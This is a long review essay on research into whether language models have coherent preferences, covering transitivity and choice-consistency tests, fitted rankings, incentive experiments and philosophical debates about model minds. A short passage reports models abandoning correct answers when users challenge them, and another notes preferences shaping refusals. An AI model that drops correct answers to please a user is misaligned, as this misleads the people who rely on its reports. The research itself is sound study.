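Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios at a time, answering with one letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and combined the results to cancel out any bias towards the first option. This bias was often strong. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always gave the same letter.

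The transitivity score covers sets of three portfolios in which a model chose A over B and B over C, or B over A and C over B. It is the share of those sets in which the model's choice between A and C was consistent with its other two choices. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5. Eleven of the twelve models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so one in seven of its sets formed a cycle. A more neutral wording of the question lowered Qwen 3 8B's score from 0.957 to 0.901.

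A few cycles don't rule out a single underlying utility function. Buchanan and Foster also trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to a utility function they had written. The trained model followed the function closely, but 5 of its 120 sets of three still formed cycles, about the same rate as Qwen 3 8B's.

The models did worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects considered a version of this axiom that concerns which option a person picks. Buchanan and Foster tested a stricter version, which says that adding a third portfolio clearly worse than both A and B must not change the odds of choosing A over B. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

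A model can get a low score without changing its usual choice. A score of 0.122 on a single menu means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. If a model had been choosing A 99% of the time, that change could lower A's share to 87%, and A would still be the usual choice.

Indecision also raises the score, and a model that always chose at random would get a perfect 1. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to make the same trade-off between return and risk, each more decisively than the last. As the strength of the choices rose from 1 to 4 on their scale, the score fell from 0.948 to 0.496. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the twelve models, but its choices responded least to differences between portfolios.

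A mixture of rankings wouldn't explain the shifts in odds. If every ranking in the mixture puts the clearly worse portfolio last, adding that portfolio as an option doesn't change how often A beats B. Something about seeing three options must have affected the answers.

### Judging moral violations

Models' moral choices are less orderly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical wellbeing. For example, a model might have to compare a boy trapping stray cats with a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse.

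The seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues took descriptions of violations from an existing collection and sorted them into six groups by how wrong people had rated them, which gave six versions of each pair. They presented every version in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. They didn't need to repeat the questions, because they could read the probability the model assigned to each answer before it produced any text.

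For each set, they checked whether one ranking agreed with the more likely answer in all 21 pairs, whether that answer also had a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and whether any mixture of rankings could produce the exact probabilities.

| Model | One ranking fits (out of 12 sets) | One ranking fits at 90% | A mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
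| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

No model passed any of the tests in all 12 sets. But 36 passes out of 60 is a fairly good result, because a single cycle anywhere in a set's 21 choices is enough to fail. With seven options, only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random would almost never pass. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles formed a cycle. Across all 60 sets, 39 of the 2,100 such groups formed cycles, or just under 2%.

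That is close to the portfolio results. Buchanan and Foster's score leaves out most of the groups that can't form a cycle, so each cycle counts for more. If we scored the moral choices the same way, taking the three options in random order, they would get about 0.95.

More worryingly, swapping the order of the two acts in every pair changed a model's ranking or the cycles in its choices in 26 of 30 cases. In the fourth version of the pairs, Gemini treated violations of physical care and sanctity as the worst, and those of authority and loyalty as the least bad. After the swap, it treated violations of authority and loyalty as the worst, and those of sanctity and physical care as the least bad.

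A bias towards one position can even make a model's choices look transitive. If an experimenter always lists options alphabetically and the model always picks the first, the model's choices will fit an alphabetical ranking. Swapping the order within every pair would reverse that ranking. Passing a transitivity test that uses only one order is therefore weak evidence that the model is responding to the items rather than to their positions.

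Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five averages fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate sets' rankings. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matched the one that the fourth version of its pairs produced in both orders.

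Averaging a model's answers over the two orders of one question can remove a bias towards a position, as it did for the portfolios. Averaging over six different versions can also hide reasonable differences in judgment, because a model may have good reason to judge a cruel act and a mildly unkind one differently. A useful intermediate test would average the two orders but keep the six versions separate.

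### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest another explanation for inconsistent choices. A model may draw on several rankings, each coherent on its own, and its combined choices can then form cycles, as majority votes can even when each voter's ranking is coherent.

The experiment used seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

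Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. They ordered the items by average win rate, then measured how far each group of three fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The three-option agent, for example, falls short by 30 percentage points, because it chooses A over C 40% of the time instead of at least 70%.

Some shortfall will occur by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicted each choice percentage from the difference between the two items' average wins. The curve could have any shape, as long as a larger difference never made the stronger item less likely to win. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and compared their average shortfall with that of the real choices. The real shortfall was significantly larger, including when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately.

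If the curve is a good approximation, this rules out a single scale with the same kind of noise for every pair, but the choices could still fit one ranking. The child choosing between a pony and two bicycles violated strong stochastic transitivity because some options were easier to compare than others, and a language model could violate it for the same reason. Wasson and colleagues' first test allows for this, and more than half of their sets passed it.

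But some of the choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The letters used as labels may also have contributed. According to the published procedure, each pair of items received two random letters and kept them in every wording and order. If a model favoured M over T, it would lean the same way each time that pair came up, and no set of utilities could account for this bias. Chawla and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the labels held fixed.

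### Counting the rankings

They then fitted a mixture model. For each comparison, the model picks ranking k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it ignores the ranking and tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry rule with that ranking's scores. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore the sum, over all the rankings, of

π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × s(k,x) / (s(k,x) + s(k,y))].

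The fit allowed up to five rankings, but some may rarely come up, so Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of rankings, the exponential of −Σ π(k) log π(k). Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two that come up 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. The mixture given earlier for the three-option agent, with weights of 35%, 30%, 30% and 5%, counts as about 3.5.

The table shows the effective number for two of the tasks, next to the average shortfall beyond what one noisy ranking would produce.

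| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess shortfall (percentage points) | Moral dilemmas: rankings | Cities: excess shortfall (percentage points) | Cities: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 1.7 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
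| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

The excess shortfalls give some support to Mazeika and colleagues' finding about size. Gemma 4 31B had smaller excess shortfalls than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, though it is also newer. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest of the seven models, had one of the worst results on moral dilemmas and by far the best on cities. The subject of the questions seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

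The best evidence for several rankings comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues held back all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. A bias towards particular letters can't easily explain this, because each held-back pair had its own random letters.

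But the gain on cities was small or absent, even though the mixture found about three or more rankings there for three of the models. Those extra rankings may describe the choices used to fit them but help little in predicting choices between new pairs.

### Plural values or something else?

Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts". The model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and later from many annotators' feedback, so it could reproduce several of their rankings.

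Their human data show what this would look like. They combined many people's answers to the same moral dilemmas and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common one. We already know that the human answers came from people with different values, but whether one language model's answers also reflect different sets of values is the hypothesis under test.

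The method also finds several rankings in the factual tasks, where there are no values to disagree about. Four of the seven models had about two or more rankings for city populations, and four did for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and reserve the term value pluralism for the moral and aesthetic tasks. But the fit gives the same kind of result in both cases, and they chose between the labels based on the subject of the question. A model could therefore be just as confused about runaway cars as about city populations.

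The number of rankings also does not track how inconsistent the choices are. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had a larger excess shortfall than GPT-OSS 20B, but the mixture had one ranking for Gemma and nearly four for GPT-OSS. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture had a single ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking for these models. Something other than a mixture must explain the inconsistencies in those cases. The highest figure, 4.89, is hard to interpret because it is close to the limit of five, and the method became less reliable with five rankings in trials on simulated data.

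A mixture of rankings can produce the three-option agent's percentages even though its majorities form a cycle. But in Wasson and colleagues' results, a mixture didn't explain any of the 24 sets of moral choices that contained cycles. Of all 60 sets, 13 fitted a mixture, and those 13 also fitted a single ranking.

Chawla and colleagues' model couldn't have produced those 24 sets either. A Bradley-Terry ranking and a coin toss are each equivalent to a mixture of exact rankings, so any combination of them must pass the sum test. But Wasson and colleagues' version of this test is very strict. If a model chose A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 95%, the sum for A over B, B over C and C over A would be 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.05 = 2.03. This is just over the limit of 2, so the model would fail despite following one ranking almost perfectly. Llama 4 had a set that passed at the 90% level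 and still didn't fit a mixture. The two studies also used different models and questions. Chawla and colleagues could settle the matter for their own data by reporting how often, and by how much, their models' choices fail the sum test.

The order and wording of the questions could also make a model appear to have several rankings. Chawla and colleagues tested for a single noisy ranking within each wording and order, but fitted the mixture to the choices from all wordings and orders together. If a model follows one ranking when an item comes first and another when it comes second, the fitted mixture will contain two rankings. The model would then resemble the adviser whose choice of meeting place depended on where she had just taught, except that an option's position on the page is no reason to prefer it.

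GPT-OSS 20B might also have followed a stable rule that compares different features in different pairs. For example, it might have compared the athlete and the executive by profession, the executive and the old woman by sex, and the old woman and the athlete by age. Much like the tenant choosing among her three houses, it would then produce the same cycle every time without changing its ranking. Chawla and colleagues mention models that compare options on several dimensions, but they test their mixture only against single rankings.

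They note in a footnote that the models behave as if they chose from several rankings, and that this implies nothing about the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings, and that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look the same. Their conclusion that language models are better understood as "containing multiple latent orderings" goes beyond the evidence, which supports the narrower claim that a mixture often predicts choices better than a single Bradley-Terry scale.

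### What a tester should report

A tester should report both how well one ranking predicts held-back choices and how large the violations are, because neither can be inferred from the other. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess shortfall of 0.02 percentage points on cities was statistically significant because there were enough trials, but it would hardly matter to anyone using the model. It also helps to report how a coin-tossing model would score, since such a model would do badly on transitivity but perfectly on Buchanan and Foster's test of irrelevant alternatives.

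She should state which kind of consistency failed. A cycle of majorities is evidence against a single ranking, a failure of strong stochastic transitivity is evidence only against a single scale with uniform noise, and a clear failure of the sum test is evidence against any mixture of rankings. The term "random utility model" can mislead, because Wasson and colleagues use it for a mixture of rankings, while Chawla and colleagues use it for one ranking with independent noise.

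The tester should report results for each order and wording before any average. If she fits several rankings, she should also report the maximum number the fit allowed and whether the extra rankings improved predictions. Running the same analysis on a factual task shows how many rankings the method finds when values aren't involved.

To find out whether a model switches between rankings, a tester would also need to look at choices made together. Chawla and colleagues' mixture picks a new ranking for every comparison and uses only how often each item beat each other item. The tester could instead ask the model to rank ten items in a single reply, and repeat the request a few hundred times. If the replies fell into a few distinct groups that matched the rankings the mixture had inferred from separate choices, the case for several rankings would be much stronger. Several of the models also write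 out their reasoning before they answer. If answers whose reasoning appeals to age fitted one ranking and those whose reasoning appeals to obeying the law fitted another, the tester would have some evidence of what makes the ranking change.

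## Whether such choices show that a language model has preferences

A language model might have no preferences even if its choices fit a single ranking. A program that always returns the larger of two numbers makes choices that never form a cycle, but nobody thinks it wants large numbers. The program lacks the connections with beliefs, reasons and other actions that Davidson used to tell one attitude from another.

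A few cycles don't show that an agent has no preferences, either, since the tenant's preferences among the three houses form a cycle and are still intelligible. Cycles are also fairly rare in language models' choices. It is harder to tell whether a model's rankings have anything to do with the rest of its behaviour.

### Offering a model what it ranks highly

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between two outcomes at a time. Some outcomes were lives saved, such as those of 1,000 people from a particular country or 60 giant pandas, and others were government policies. The utilities they fitted to each model's choices predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

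Zhou and Ackerman then gave the same models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such pairs, and used similar comparisons to test other changes to the prompt.

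The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties.

| First version against second version | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
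| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first average runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any real effect is small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the high-ranked outcome. Larger gaps in utility didn't change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Urging the models to do well produced a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve.

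Zhou and Ackerman argue that choice experiments don't find desires of the kind that motivate animals. A model can rank one outcome above another without being motivated to bring it about.

But an incentive also depends on belief, as it did for the woman betting on a horse. Suppose the model assigns probability q to the sponsor keeping the promise, extra effort would raise its chance of winning by d, and the outcome is worth u to it. The effort is then worth q × d × u. If the model thinks the competition is fictional, q is close to 0, and even an outcome it strongly wants won't make it try harder. The harmful outcomes did affect the writing, so the models weren't ignoring the promises. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and that training could affect the writing whether or not a model believes the promise.

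Urging may also have helped the models infer what kind of text the judges would like, rather than making them care more. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average. A conscientious translator might also work equally carefully whichever charity receives the money, even though she has a favourite.

Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned rankings, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern. But they also report, in their review of earlier work, that Katarina Slama and colleagues found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance. A ranking of nationalities could therefore affect a model's advice about aid even if it doesn't motivate the model to perform tasks better.

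### Choosing a task and then doing it

Experimenters can make the consequences more believable by letting the model's choice determine what it does next. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks had outputs of the same length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in the more capable models.

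A person who has to sort the words is worse off for having chosen badly. We are trying to find out, among other things, whether this is also true of a language model. The experiment therefore shows that a model's choice determines its next action, but not that the action matters to the model.

The models also almost always preferred "leisure" questions to real questions from Quora. Wang and colleagues had a language model produce the leisure questions by working backwards from what models wrote when they could write anything. But the models favoured well-written questions in general, so writing quality may explain part of this result.

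Some developers run such tests themselves. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with its Claude models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report the models' revealed preferences on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) adds that Anthropic's assessment of model welfare also covers self-interactions, expressions that might indicate welfare, and the ending of conversations.

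Wang and colleagues don't say how the cards treat inconsistent answers. This matters because a model could have an average score near zero for difficulty either because it is indifferent to difficulty or because it seeks hard tasks in some settings and avoids them in others.

### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask more generally whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

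According to five conditions drawn from theories of mental representation, a system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure like that of the things they represent, and result from a selective process such as evolution or training.

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the contents of the board's 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. A probe might find information that the model never uses, but Goldstein and Levinstein cite other studies in which models' outputs depended on their internal states. They conclude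 that language models meet all five conditions.

This is good evidence that models represent things, but representing an Othello board is different from wanting to win. Desires need a connection with action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such a connection inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as file systems, can divide a large job into steps, test their work and change a plan that fails. But users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Training, standing instructions and user requests also pull the agents' behaviour in different directions, with no clear order of priority. The worry that users set the goals seems the weakest, since an employee can want to finish a job that someone else gave her.

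Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have preferences, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. This second reply can be tested, because if it is right, the answers should vary with what users seem to want. It can't easily explain why swapping the order of two moral violations changes a model's ranking of them, since the user presumably wants the same thing in either order.

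### Could a model mean what it outputs?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the intentions they would need to mean anything. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or sports equipment. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and speakers give them meaning by following the conventions of a language. Speakers can do this without thinking about the conventions, as long as they have implicit beliefs about what words mean and implicit intentions to use them that way.

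Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models have neither. A model processes text as tokens, which may be fragments of words, and the token for "bat" has the same numerical code in both senses. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. It also picks its output partly at random and may give incompatible answers to the same question. Sita also chooses freely between wordings, but hers all express the same thought.

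If they are right, a model that outputs "I'd rather write metaphors" hasn't reported a preference.

The point about numerical codes is weak, because the code is only where the processing starts. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the model updates the code with information from other words, so "bat" can produce different internal states in a text about caves and one about cricket. They also argue that representing the world can be a good way to predict text. Othello-GPT's internal states, for example, tracked a board that never appeared in its training data.

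Another reply, from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, is that a word can get its meaning from its history in a community. Someone who has read only one thing about Peano, the false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, can still refer to him when she repeats it. The words in the text a language model learns from have the same kind of history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who points out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they can't show that models have this intention, but they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

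Even if the sceptical argument succeeds, it applies directly only to what a model says. Rats reveal preferences for flavours without meaning anything by their choices. Similarly, a coding agent's command can delete a file whether or not the command means anything. A sceptic about preferences would still have to show that such actions serve none of the agent's goals.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make the positive case from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Davidson and Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. A good explanation should be accurate, easy to use, and helpful for predicting behaviour in many different circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will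 want to. But if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the assumption that it believes us helps us predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model's occasional inconsistencies to human shivering, which beliefs and desires don't explain either. But if a model answered every question inconsistently, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

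The rankings that researchers fit to language models' choices are accurate and easy to use. But Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that the rankings do badly on the third criterion, because they predict other choices of the same kind but not how well a model writes. Anyone who treats coherence as a working assumption can still use the rankings to predict choices without assuming that they describe what the model is trying to achieve. On the constitutive view, this narrowness is a bigger problem than a few cycles in the model's choices, since Davidson's argument requires preferences to be connected with other attitudes and actions.

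### Which agent has to be coherent?

Suppose the three-option agent is a language model, and an experimenter asks each question in a new conversation. If every conversation is a separate agent, then one agent chose A over B, another chose B over C, and a third chose C over A. Proponents of the constitutive view then have no cycle to explain, but the percentages describe a population of agents rather than any one agent's preferences.

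If the experimenter asked the model for all three choices in one conversation, its input would include its earlier answers, and its later answers might match them only because consistent text is more likely.

Zhou and Ackerman's results are hard to explain by treating conversations as separate agents, because the models' rankings were stable enough to predict most held-back choices. They did measure choices and effort with different prompts, but this explanation would require that the writing prompts in particular produced agents with different preferences.

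If the trained model is the agent, contradictions between conversations count against its coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests for them by asking a model each of 175 questions 20 times and having another language model sort the answers into incompatible groups. The questions are either high-stakes or have clear-cut answers, so indifference is unlikely to explain contradictions. According to the paper's subtitle, models with extra training on narrow material contradict themselves.

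A third candidate is a character that the model presents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss evidence that different characters correspond to different regions of a model's internal activity. In their example, a user becomes attached to a character called Aura, starts a new conversation and steers the same model back to Aura. They distinguish three views:

- On the virtual-instance view, the mind belongs to one run of the model. It ends if the company switches to another model, even if the user's conversation continues.
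- On the instance-persona view, it is the part of one run that stays in a single character's region.
- On the model-persona view, it includes every run of the same model in that region, so the user really has found Aura again.

On the third view, one Aura could hold contradictory beliefs in two simultaneous conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person holding different beliefs at different times. But Davidson's restriction of cycles to a single moment is hard to apply here, because several conversations can take place at once without sharing information. If the regions have no natural boundaries, Beckmann and Butlin think it may be better to say that the model produces brief simulations than that it contains lasting minds. They regard the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the question (*This Is So Claude!*, 2026).

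An experimenter could test whether characters matter by instructing a model to play one character throughout, then another. If each character's choices fitted a ranking and the cycles appeared only when the experimenter combined the two sets of choices, we would have a reason to attribute preferences to the characters. The several rankings that Chawla and colleagues inferred would then also have a source that could be checked independently.

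### Self-correction or compliance?

If coherence is a norm, the next step is to show a model its conflicting choices. Brief searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that did this and recorded which choice the model gave up, though one may exist. The closest evidence is about factual questions.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that when a user challenges a model's answer without offering another, the model often abandons correct answers, but neither challenging it nor asking again repairs wrong ones. This looks more like compliance than checking, since we would expect a model that checked its work to fix at least some mistakes. When users do propose an answer, almost all the effect comes from the proposed words rather than the disagreement. An experimenter who shows a model a cycle in its choices should therefore avoid hinting at which choice to change.

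An experimenter could use Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed axioms as a control. She could show a model that it has violated transitivity, and separately that it has violated reversed transitivity, then compare how often it revises its choices in each case. She could also ask it to reconsider three choices that already fit a ranking. If it changed those just as readily, its revisions of cyclic choices would be poor evidence that it accepts transitivity.

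A model that sincerely corrects a cycle in its choices may not keep the correction. Unless the system saves a memory, the next conversation starts with the same trained model and none of the earlier discussion. The model could still have Føllesdal's second-order disposition, because it might correct the cycle every time someone points it out, but it would need what Levi calls therapy in every conversation.

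### Choice, statement, effort and inner workings

The case for saying that a model prefers, for example, writing metaphors to sorting words would be much stronger if several kinds of evidence agreed.

| Evidence | What we would expect if it has the preference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | It chooses metaphors in either order and under different wordings, even at some cost to its other goals | Better writing in one of the prompts |
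| Statement | It says it would rather write metaphors, although it could say it has no preference | Repetition of what people say about dull work |
| Effort | It works harder when success lets it write metaphors next | Hints about what the judge wants |
| Inner workings | Changing one internal state changes its choices, statements and effort together | A general effect on its output |

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with where the models went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose, and found reliable correlations. The agreement was stronger in some models than in others, and perturbations changed the responses.

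How well a model's choices match its stated preferences also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models. When the models could be neutral or abstain while stating their preferences, the preferences they did state matched their forced choices better. But when they could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to about zero or below, because the models were so often neutral. Many forced choices may therefore come from models that have no preference between the options.

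*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences fitted to models' answers failed to predict some of the models' choices in games. The comparison used only the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity far more closely than a person's brain. That could help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a model that wants to write metaphors might work differently inside from one that makes the same choices but wants to avoid metaphors and always chooses badly. A probe that predicts the choice wouldn't be enough, because it might only detect which answer the model is about to give. Researchers would have to change the state the probe detects and see what else changes. If only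 the choice between A and B changed, they would have found part of how the model answers such questions. If the model also described the tasks differently and put more work into getting the one it now favoured, that would be much stronger evidence that they had changed what it wanted.
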